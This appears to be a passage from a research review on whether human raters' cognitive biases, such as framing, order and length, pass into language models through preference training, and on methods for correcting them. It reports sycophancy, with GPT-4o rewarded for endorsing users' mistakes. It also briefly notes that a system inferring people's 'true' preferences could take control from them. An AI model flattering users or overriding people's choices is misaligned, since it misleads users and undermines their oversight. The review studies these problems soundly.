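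The relative weight of two rewards can decide whether a bias grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward subtracts 0.3 points for endorsing a user's mistake, while user feedback adds 0.7. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, endorsing the mistake lowers the total reward by 0.10 points. If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, endorsing it raises the total by 0.10 points, and light training will start to encourage it. Each reward might still look reasonable when tested alone.

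OpenAI's checks before release had a related weakness, because they relied partly on whether users liked the model, which is a poor way to detect that it has learned to please them too much. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

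The episode shows that this kind of problem can reach a widely used product, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rater bias. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up data. The feedback also came from users judging their own conversations, and their preferences may differ from those of paid raters following instructions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, OpenAI says that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

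### Order, wording and screen layout

There seems to be no comparable evidence that the effects of order, wording or screen layout on human raters have carried over into a language-model policy. Researchers have trained policies on simulated cognitive biases, but those experiments assume what the bias is. In the driving game described earlier, changing the question affected the resulting driving, but the groups were very small and the questions differed in substance.

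The closest experiment with language models used an AI judge instead of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote pairs of scoring instructions that either emphasized or suppressed a value such as empathy or social harmony, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the judge's scores for 1,000 steps. Emphasizing the value raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppressing it. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. The paired instructions also differed in meaning as well as wording, so the experiment didn't test framing alone. It does show that changing a judge's instructions can alter a policy trained on its scores, even when the policy isn't given those instructions.

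Without direct evidence, the best guide is how each effect enters the reward model. If responses are shown in random order, a small order effect doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n picks the same response. A wording effect could be more serious, because the reward model can learn it from the text and training can then amplify it like any other cue. If the wording adds half a point to cautious responses, as in the earlier example, and the penalty weight is 0.5, the ideal formula would raise the share of cautious responses from 30% to 54%. The half point is an assumption, and nobody has measured such a shift among preference raters.

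Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for traces of raters' working conditions in released models. They would measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings and how much of the response this takes up before any advice. Even if they found the pattern they predict, it could have come from pretraining or from developers' instructions to raters.

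## Whether framing effects in finished models come from raters

Finished language models show cognitive biases of their own, including framing effects. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested models on decision scenarios written by psychologists and found behavior that fit a human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. It is tempting to conclude that the models inherited these biases from raters, but that would require three things to be true:

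- Tuning changes the bias.
- Preference labels, rather than some other part of tuning, cause the change.
- The labels cause it because they contain raters' own framing effects.

Testing a model before and after tuning can show whether tuning changes a bias. To show that the labels caused the change, researchers have to vary the labels and keep everything else the same. They also need to know how framing changed the raters' choices before they can attribute the change to raters' framing effects.

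### How a model could inherit a framing effect

If every rater answers the same badly worded question, the reward model may learn a fixed preference, for example for cautious responses. Framing effects in finished models are different, because the model's answer changes when the user's question is reworded. Raters could pass on this sensitivity only if the wording of the prompts affected their choices.

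Suppose a preference dataset contains both versions of the disease problem, each with one response recommending the certain program and another recommending the gamble. If raters choose as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, most labels will favor the certain program in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version. The reward model can learn both preferences, and a policy trained on its scores could learn to reverse its advice when the wording changes.

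But framing effects probably also influence what people write. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, has learned from a vast amount of that writing, so it could pick up the same reversal before any rater is involved.

### Models before and after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that compared base models from three families with instruction-tuned versions, which had been trained on example prompts with suitable answers. One of the tuned versions had also been through RLHF. The models are now old, but the comparison is still useful because it covers several stages of training.

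The researchers studied three biases. The decoy effect makes people more likely to choose an option when a clearly worse version of it is added. The certainty effect is a preference for sure outcomes. People may prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but switch to the $3,000 when the chances rise to 80% and 100%, even though their ratio is the same. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises. None of these is a pure framing effect, because each test changes the options or the subject matter as well as the presentation.

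Each score in the table is the share of answers that fit the bias in the test condition minus the share in a control condition. A score of 0.20 means the model gave such answers 20 percentage points more often in the test condition than in the control condition.

| Model | Tuning | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments | Decoy, cheaper target | Decoy, costlier target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
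| DaVinci (GPT-3) | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mistral | None | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

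The certainty and belief scores are higher after tuning in all three families, although the difference in certainty between T5 and Flan-T5 isn't statistically significant. With 840 questions in the certainty test and 1,344 in the belief test, most of these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The decoy results are less consistent.

But a low score doesn't always mean that a model is unbiased. In the decoy test, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was, so a decoy had little chance to influence its choice between the others. When the prompt included a few unrelated questions and answers to show the format, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's score without examples. Tuning may mostly have taught Mistral to answer the question, which let an existing bias show. The other base models' scores stayed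 low even with examples, so this can't explain all the differences.

The table gives little evidence that preference labels caused the change. Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct had only instruction tuning, so preference labels can't directly explain their higher scores. The best evidence for an effect of RLHF is that the certainty score rose from 0.24 in DaVinci-002 to 0.67 in DaVinci-003, though the score for belief in valid arguments barely changed. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI didn't publish their training data. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training data make it hard to identify what caused the biases.

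### Moral dilemmas and the answer "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) first compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing over taking action, and this omission bias was stronger in the models than in people. They found the same bias in a second study with 474 people and in a third, with 491 people, that used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

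They also found that most of the models favored the answer "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a person on an important call whose roommate needs help. One version asks whether to leave the call and help, and the other asks whether to stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is inconsistent, because the first answer means staying and the second means leaving. In the Reddit dilemmas, the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

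The effect of inaction could also be very large. When helping others required no action, the models chose to help 99.25% of the time on average, compared with about half the time when it did. People chose to help about half the time in both cases.

To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version tuned as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. All three started from the same kind of base model, so the chatbot tuning probably produced the difference, unless the base model had trouble with the task, as GPT-3 did in the decoy test.

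Centaur is a useful control because it suggests that tuning on human decisions doesn't necessarily create these biases. But it was trained on more than 10 million decisions that people made for themselves in 160 experiments, whereas preference labels record which chatbot response raters liked. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also raises doubts about how Centaur makes its predictions.

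Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases likely arise when developers tune models for use as chatbots. That tuning usually combines written examples, preference labels and safety training, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Maier told Dolan that asking people to rate responses isn't enough to detect and avoid such biases, which is a weaker claim than saying that the raters introduced them.

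The yes–no bias is hard to explain as one that raters passed on, because people showed much less of it in the same dilemmas. Preference labels could still have caused it. If raters rightly prefer "no" when a user asks whether to mix two dangerous cleaning products, a model might learn to say "no" too often in other situations. The bias would then come from the model's poor generalization rather than from framing effects in the raters. Omission bias is more likely to have come from raters because people have it too, but developers' instructions to be cautious could also produce it.

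The preference for "no" also appears outside moral dilemmas. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements, a tendency called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned toward "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes/no options raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. If raters had passed on their own acquiescence bias, we would expect the models to lean toward "yes".

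### How much the test matters

The size of these biases depends heavily on the test. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgments.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize Cheung, Maier and Lieder for using only 13 paired dilemmas, and they build a test with 218. In one pair, a friend can euthanize a badly injured deer. The first version asks whether to have the friend do it, and the second, in which the friend is about to do it, asks whether to stop them. Answering "no" to both means doing nothing each time, even though the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias.

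| Model family | Omission bias, smaller model | Omission bias, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion parameters) | 55.0% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5 (9 and 27 billion) | 27.4% | 16.5% |

The larger model showed less omission bias in every family. Lee and colleagues didn't examine the models' preference data, but a developer probably uses similar data for different sizes of the same model. If so, raters' choices can't fully explain why the bias differs by 38 percentage points between two Llama models.

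The test can't distinguish omission bias from a preference for the word "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions of each scenario. The roommate questions can, since a model that prefers inaction would answer "no" to leaving the meeting and "yes" to staying. Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which AI personas representing different moral theories disagreed. The models showed omission bias in about 30% of these scenarios on average, compared with 17% in a random sample of all valid scenarios, so rates from the selected scenarios don't describe moral dilemmas in general.

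### Swapping the tuning data

If tuning data creates biases, giving two base models the same data should make their biases more alike. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this with OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned each base model on each dataset three times, with a different random seed each time.

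The researchers scored every tuned model on 32 biases, then treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Thirty of the biases, including the framing effect, came from the benchmark of 30,000 tests in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024).

Models from the same base were about 11% closer to each other than models from different bases. Models with the same tuning data were about 4% closer than models with different data, while random groupings gave a difference of about 1%. The base model therefore mattered more than the tuning data, but the groups still overlapped a great deal. Grouping by base scored only 0.10 on a measure of how distinct the groups are, which runs from −1 to 1. The base also mattered more among versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

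These results are consistent with the finding that tuning changes biases. On the belief test with valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 before its original tuning and −0.32 afterward, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the tuning data, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. Tuning seems to have brought out a bias whose direction depended mainly on the base model.

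The distances could also hide a real effect of the data. Suppose one base model scores 0 on a framing test and another scores 0.5, and a dataset adds 0.2 to both. The models would still group by base model, even though the dataset had made both more biased. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference came from their pretraining text.

For the question about raters, the experiment's most important limitation is that Tulu-2 and Flan, as used here, consist of example answers, not preference labels, so it doesn't test whether raters' choices can add a bias. It does show that researchers need to rule out the base model as the source of a bias. Some bias scores also changed substantially from one random seed to another, so comparing a single base model with a single tuned version could be misleading.

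### Reward models trained on the same labels

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, ran a similar comparison with preference data. They extended the earlier study in which reward models scored one-word answers about the greatest and worst things ever. Across ten public reward models, those based on Llama tended to rank words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than those based on Gemma, which ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The language models showed the same difference before they were made into reward models.

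The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same preference pairs and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. HelpSteer3-Preference has about 40,000. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

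Both models were trained on the same labels, so the labels can't explain the remaining gap. Training on them did bring the models closer together, though. The Gemma model came to score words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama model did the same for words such as "families".

But the design can't detect a bias that the labels add to every model. If raters' framing added half a point to cautious responses in both reward models, the gap between the models would stay the same. Christian and colleagues also measured preferences for words associated with certain values, not sensitivity to framing. Their result shows that a bias in a reward model may come from its base model even after training on many human choices.

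### Survey questions that sway people

If raters pass on their framing effects, tuning should make models respond to rewording more like people do. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models on questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They changed the questions in five ways known to influence people, such as replacing "allow" with "forbid" and reversing the order of the answers. They also added three kinds of typo, which don't usually change people's answers. This produced 2,578 pairs of questions, and each model answered each version 50 times.

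No model matched the human pattern for all five changes. The closest was the largest Llama 2 base model, which hadn't been through RLHF. Llama 2 base models were generally more responsive to the five changes, particularly changes in wording, than their chat versions, which had been through both instruction tuning and RLHF. The chat models were more sensitive to typos. Typos significantly affected both versions in 29 comparisons. The effect was larger for the chat model in 23 of these, and it was 81% larger on average.

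This is evidence against the idea that RLHF generally makes models copy people's framing effects. It doesn't rule out inheritance in particular cases, because Llama 2's raters may have seen few prompts that used "allow" or "forbid". When the researchers removed the middle option from a scale, the chat models usually shifted toward the mild options on either side more than the base models did. People shift the same way, so this result fits inheritance better.

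### An experiment that could identify raters as the source

These studies give good evidence that tuning changes models' biases, strengthening some and weakening others. They give only weak evidence that preference labels are responsible, because most of the comparisons combine RLHF with other training. None of the studies measured framing effects in the raters who supplied the labels. The evidence that labels are responsible is stronger for models' tendency to agree with the user, because researchers have found that tendency in the labels themselves.

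A better experiment would start with one base model and one set of responses, and collect labels under opposed framings. For example, the prompts could describe a patient choosing between surgery and another treatment, with half the raters reading that 90% of patients survive the surgery and the other half that 10% die. All raters would choose between the same two responses, one recommending surgery and the other advising against it. The labels would show a framing effect if, for instance, 70% of raters preferred the response recommending surgery with the "survive" wording, compared with 50% with the "die" wording.

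The researchers could use these labels to answer two questions. The first is whether framing can make a model favor surgery in general. To test this, they would train one copy of the base model on each group's labels. Both copies would receive the same neutral prompt, which gives both the survival and death rates. If the copy trained on the "survive" labels recommended surgery more often than the other copy on new prompts, the framing would have passed into the model.

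To test whether the model also becomes sensitive to wording, they would train another two copies on prompts with the original wordings. One would receive the labels that raters gave for each wording. The other would receive pooled labels, with 60% favoring surgery under both wordings. Ideally, the first copy would learn a reward gap of 0.85 in favor of surgery with the "survive" wording and no gap with the "die" wording, while the second would learn a gap of 0.41 with both. If the first copy's advice then depended more on the wording than the second's did, the raters' framing effect would be the likely cause. Any sensitivity in the second copy would have to come from somewhere else, such as the base model.

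The researchers would need to repeat each training run with several random seeds, and preferably with another base model. They should also test the models on unrelated decisions, because a model could learn the raters' reaction to surgery statistics without becoming more sensitive to framing in general. Before tuning, they should give the base model a few examples of the answer format, so that they don't mistake a model that has learned to answer the question for one that has learned a bias.

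## Correcting for rater bias after the labels are collected

A developer who suspects that framing affected a preference dataset usually can't ask the same raters again, so any correction has to happen during training. Researchers have tried fitting an order effect alongside the scores, giving suspect labels less weight, filtering out unreliable raters and removing the influence of cues such as length. All of these corrections need information beyond the choices themselves, such as a record of which response came first or a few answers the developer knows are correct.

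### Fitting the order effect

Presentation order is the easiest effect to correct. Davidson and Beaver's version of the Bradley–Terry model adds a bonus, b, to the first response's score. Developers can estimate b along with the scores during training, then leave it out when they use the scores. Suppose raters choose response A 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds of choosing A are 1.39 and 0.41. Half their difference is b, 0.49, and their average is the gap in quality between the two responses, 0.90.

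Cai and colleagues prove that b can be found without showing any pair in both orders, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses and include at least one loop in which the order effects don't cancel. Suppose A comes first against B, B comes first against C, and C comes first against A. The three quality gaps add up to zero around the loop, so the log-odds of choosing the first response add up to 3b.

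Datasets with only two responses per prompt contain no loops, because each response appears in a single pair. If every response had its own freely chosen score, those scores could account for any order effect. A reward model can still estimate the order term b, since it has to give similar texts similar scores, but the estimate will be wrong if responses in one position tend to be better. For example, stronger models may have filled the second slot more often in HelpSteer2-Preference. The estimated bias would then include some of their real advantage.

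Cai and colleagues apply the order term to 21 AI judges, each with its own b. Their method, DIAL, removes the judges' order effects to find the ranking they share, then adjusts that ranking using a limited set of human comparisons. DIAL needs fewer human labels because adjusting the shared ranking can require estimating only one number, while ranking the 20 chatbots in their Chatbot Arena data from human votes alone requires estimating 19. The human-only method needed 800 comparisons before it produced usable scores in every trial, while DIAL ranked the chatbots well with fewer.

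The AI judges' ranking can also be wrong, so DIAL chooses how much to rely on it by estimating how well each level of reliance would predict human comparisons left out of the fit. In a test that limited the AI judges to 2,000 verdicts, this adaptive version improved as human labels accumulated, while a version that always relied on the judges' ranking hardly improved.

DIAL treats the human comparisons as the standard and has no term for the order in which raters saw the responses. A developer could add one if the dataset recorded that order, but it would probably help little, because position seems to have a small average effect on human raters.

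### Giving suspect labels less weight

The rationality parameter β offers a more general correction. When A scores one point above B, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 73% if β is 1, but only 52% if β is 0.1. If A and B start with equal scores, a label with a β of 0.1 moves the scores a tenth as much as a label with a β of 1.

Horter and colleagues set β separately for each label. An AI judge reads the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice, then estimates D, the chance that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. The formula is:

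β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.3 therefore has a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.05, so the formula is close to a hard cutoff.

Horter and colleagues took questions from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, which covers 29 cognitive biases, and turned each into a pair of answers, one biased and one unbiased. They generated the labels without human raters, in fixed proportions, usually three for the biased answer and one for the unbiased answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, used its scores to tune a version of Mistral 7B, and tested the tuned model on 2,900 new questions. The table shows how often it gave the unbiased answer.

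| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Ordinary training (β = 1) | Variable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any tuning, Mistral gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Ordinary training on mostly biased labels almost eliminated these answers, while training with a variable β made them more common than before tuning. The variable β didn't seem to harm the model's general truthfulness, since its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, didn't change significantly.

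Setting β to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for every label was no better than ordinary training. If the two answers start with equal scores, each label pushes the score gap in proportion to its β. With three biased labels against one unbiased label, the unbiased answer ends up ahead only if:

β(unbiased label) > 3 · β(biased label)

Lowering every β by the same factor can't satisfy this condition. The judge therefore has to assess the chosen answer as well as the question. Horter and colleagues confirmed this on BRU, a smaller set of 205 questions. When β depended only on how likely the question was to trigger a bias, the model gave the unbiased answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as with ordinary training. When β depended on the chosen answer, the model gave the unbiased answer 54.6% of the time.

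### How much depends on the AI judge

In this experiment, the AI judge largely determined what the reward model learned. Every question had at least one label on each side, so when β works like a switch, the judge's verdict determines which labels count. The judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs, while the tuned model's success rate was 67.6% with three biased labels for each unbiased one. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with a reward model trained directly on the judge's verdicts, so it is unclear what the simulated human labels contributed. Because β can't reverse a label, the method couldn't correct a question on which every rater had chosen the biased answer.

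The method's effect on individual biases also depended on the judge's accuracy. The judge was more than 85% accurate on 21 types of bias, and for each of them the method raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. On four other types, the judge was less than 55% accurate, and the method raised that share by at most one point.

The judge also needed some known answers because it got certain biases systematically backward. Horter and colleagues checked it on 20 solved examples of each type and reversed its scores where necessary. This would be difficult with ordinary preference data, because nobody has recorded which bias each pair might trigger, and many pairs have no agreed answer. A stronger judge may not need the adjustment. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the biased answer on the BRU questions 98% of the time without the adjustment.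 The tuned model did better than the untuned one on that set too, but with only 21 test questions the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Finding bad labels without a judge

Luo and colleagues look for errors by checking each label against the pattern in the others. They give every label a weight between 0 and 1. A label with a weight of 1 counts in full, one with a weight of one half has no effect, and one with a weight of 0 counts as the opposite preference. They first train a policy on all the labels with direct preference optimization, then lower the weights of labels that the policy strongly contradicts, train again and repeat. A penalty on lowering weights keeps most of them at exactly 1.

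The tuned model's win rate didn't fall as the share of artificially flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it stayed above that of a model trained in the ordinary way on labels without added errors.

This approach needs the initial policy to be roughly right. Reversing every label and replacing every w with 1 − w leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the labels alone aren't enough to tell which set is correct. Luo and colleagues choose between the two sets by starting from an ordinary fit, which assumes that most labels are correct. If most raters share a framing bias, the initial policy will learn it, and labels from the raters who resisted it will look wrong. The data from Horter and colleagues has three biased labels for every unbiased one, so this method would probably reverse the wrong labels there.

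Close comparisons remain a problem here. Luo and colleagues prove that, with one label per pair, finding every reversed label requires score gaps between the two responses that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 10,000 pairs, the gaps would need to be about 9, so large that raters would choose the lower-scoring response roughly once in 10,000 comparisons.

### Filtering or down-weighting raters

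When several people label each pair, a developer can estimate how reliable each rater is. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that every pair has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie. For each rater, they estimate the chance of each answer given each true preference. They start with rough estimates, use them to work out the most likely true preferences, update the estimates to match, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. A rater's reliability is the average chance of giving the right answer.

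These estimates can capture habits as well as carelessness. A rater who avoids taking sides will have a high chance of answering "tie" whatever the correct label is. If the labels A and B follow the order on the screen, the estimates will also show when a rater leans toward the second response.

Huang and colleagues then reduce the weight of pairs on which reliable raters disagree. If all the raters are equally reliable, the measure of agreement is 1 for a 5–0 vote, 0.28 for a 4–1 vote and 0.03 for a 3–2 vote. However, the training weight computed from this measure never falls below one half, so even an evenly split pair keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard training methods.

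The method's weakness is that it measures reliability by agreement with other raters. Suppose nine out of ten raters prefer cautious responses because of how the instructions are worded, and the tenth doesn't. The method will tend to treat the tenth rater as unreliable and give the biased pairs full weight because most raters agree on them.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each rater's training loss by a reliability score. The score combines four measures of the rater's self-consistency: over time, across different wordings, across different orders and between related items. It depends on how the developer combines them. If a rater scores 0.9 on three measures but 0.3 on wording, averaging gives 0.75, while the strictest option, taking the lowest value, gives 0.3.

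A rater with unusual but stable opinions would keep full weight under this approach. So would a rater who always picks the longer response, because a fixed bias is consistent. If a change of wording sways every rater equally, all the weights fall by the same factor and the fitted scores don't change.

Filtering also changes whose judgments count. When Ghafouri and colleagues applied it to PluriHarms, the majority label changed for many prompts, but there is no independent standard for judging whether the new labels were better.

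### Penalizing a content cue

Developers often correct for length by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each extra word, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Xu and colleagues showed that comparisons alone aren't enough to determine how much of a response's score comes from a cue such as length. Standard software still produces an estimate, which relies on the assumption that quality is unrelated to the cue and therefore that any link between length and score is bias.

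Suppose scores rise by 0.5 points for every extra 100 words, with 0.2 points coming from bias and 0.3 from better content. The correction removes all 0.5 points. Long responses were overrated by 0.2 points per 100 words before the correction and are underrated by 0.3 afterward. In this simple case, the correction helps only if more than half of the increase comes from bias.

Xu and colleagues found both outcomes when they corrected AI judges. Some of their tests came from LLMBar, a set of response pairs with human verdicts. In its adversarial subsets, such as Neighbor and Manual, the worse response is superficially attractive. In the other tests, a judge had to pick the best of several summaries or answers.

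| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Neighbor | Agreement with human verdict | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, Manual | Agreement with human verdict | 63% | 80% |
| LLMBar, Natural | Agreement with human verdict | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval (summaries) | Share of best items found | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar (chatbot answers) | Share of best items found | 58% | 52% |

The gains on LLMBar are large, but Xu and colleagues fitted those corrections using the human verdicts, which showed that length was misleading on those pairs. A developer without such labels wouldn't know whether a dataset was more like Neighbor or SummEval. The losses may be smaller than they look. GPT-4 ranked the answers in Nectar and tends to rank detailed answers higher, so a correction that reduced a real length bias could lower agreement with those rankings.

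A small set of trusted labels can help a developer decide whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues applied it only when it did at least as well as no correction on a few trusted comparisons. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality, although their sample can't rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. However, even with 40 trusted comparisons, the rule applied the correction in only 59% of the trials where length was misleading.

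### Matched rewrites

Comparing two versions of the same content measures a cue's influence more directly. Xu and colleagues wrote terse and verbose versions of each answer and had AI judges compare them. If both versions have the same quality, the quality terms cancel, and the log-odds of choosing the verbose one depend only on the judge's preference for length and the order effect. With order balanced, a judge that picks the verbose version 70% of the time adds about 0.85 to the log-odds for length.

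The verdicts could narrow down the length bonus only when the researchers treated the two versions of each answer as equal in quality. Under that assumption, changing the bonus by a point in either direction lowered the log-likelihood by as much as 173 in the largest test, which used 40 answers. When they instead treated every version as a separate answer with its own quality, the same change made no difference to how well the model fit the verdicts. The judges were AIs, but the same calculation would work for human raters.

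A developer can also use matched rewrites to train a reward model. If half the labels on a matched pair favor the verbose version and half favor the terse one, the training loss is lowest when the model gives both the same score. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about a hundred biased pairs gave a reward model a clear preference for lists, which suggests that a modest number of balanced pairs might weaken such a preference.

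Matched rewrites still rely on someone's judgment that the two versions are equally good. A rewrite meant to change only the length can easily add useful detail, as with the short and long answers about exercise described earlier. Training the model to score both versions equally would then teach it to ignore that detail.

### Separating values from bias

The problem with length is one case of a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* divides behavior into what a person wants and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Any set of wants is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner.

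Raters who usually choose confident responses may value confidence or merely be biased toward it. They may even dislike it and consistently choose the opposite of what they want. Their labels would look the same in all three cases.

The paper shows that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. One extra instruction can reverse both the wants and the planner in a description of a person, and the reversed description predicts exactly the same behavior. The account we would find reasonable is also complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include many such details.

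To illustrate the problem, the paper describes a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confident manner that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same action.

To choose between such explanations, a learner needs assumptions about what people plausibly want or what counts as a mistake, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Advocates of correction can reply that people judge one another's biases all the time and often agree. Almost everyone would call an order effect a mistake, which justifies removing it. The laws of probability similarly justify correcting answers to the Linda problem. People are much less likely to agree on whether raters who chose the more cautious response were biased.

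A developer who leaves the labels uncorrected is also making an assumption about how people choose. Ordinary training sets β to 1 for every label, so the reward model treats every consistent preference as something raters value.

### When the model of the rater is wrong

Any correction relies on a model of how raters choose, and that model will never be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much harm a small error in a model of human behavior can do in learning from demonstrations, where a person performs a task and the learner infers the goal. In the worst case, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the assumed behavior is arbitrarily close to the real behavior. The paper constructs this case by changing the person's behavior only at the exact actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen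 in practice.

More encouragingly, they also prove that if the chance of each action changes smoothly enough with the person's goals, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Experiments with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, fit this result. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers shifted the assumed behavior from nearly ideal play toward how people really played, the learner's estimate of the pad's location improved.

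Hong and colleagues assume that a correct model of the person would identify a single reward. Their result therefore supports improving a good model, but it doesn't help a developer choose between rival explanations that fit the person's choices equally well.

In simulations from *Human irrationality*, a learner that treated systematically biased people as merely noisy sometimes did worse than one that ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess. In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noise.

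Biased behavior can be more informative than rational behavior if the learner models the bias correctly. In one simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to work out which of four sets of goals the driver had. Drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever their goals, so watching them removed less than 1% of the learner's uncertainty. Watching short-sighted drivers removed about half, because those who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, while the other short-sighted drivers merged.

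These results support correcting preference data for biases whose direction is well established. Suppose the wording of a question adds 0.5 points to the ratings of cautious responses. If a developer wrongly believes that it subtracts 0.5 points and adds 0.5 to compensate, the error doubles to a full point. Psychology doesn't reliably predict the direction of the bias for most wordings, and none of these experiments used human choices between chatbot responses.

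### Overruling what people chose

A correction that changes which response scores higher overrides the choices of people who preferred the other one. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide what people truly prefer risks being paternalistic, but they say they reinterpret choices only in situations where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally.

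This defense works for the Linda problem, but it is weaker for the disease problem, which has no correct answer. If an AI judge marked every choice of the certain program as a product of framing, the reward model would learn the judge's attitude to risk instead of the public's. The more of people's behavior the learner attributes to bias, the more room it also has to overrule them. *Occam's razor* warns that a system trying to serve an irrational person's inferred preferences could have reason to take control away from that person.

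Coyne's distinction between raters' roles also affects how defensible a correction is. Overruling raters who misapply company policy is easier to defend than overruling a representative panel that has the authority to decide.

Developers could test a correction by showing raters some of the choices it reversed, explaining why it reversed them, and asking whether the raters agree with the changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic did something similar with students who had contradicted themselves about bets.

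## Ways of collecting preferences that reduce framing effects

Developers who haven't yet collected labels can change what raters see and what they have to do, which avoids some of the guesswork of correcting the labels later. Some changes, such as balancing which response comes first, cost almost nothing, while others multiply the cost of every label.

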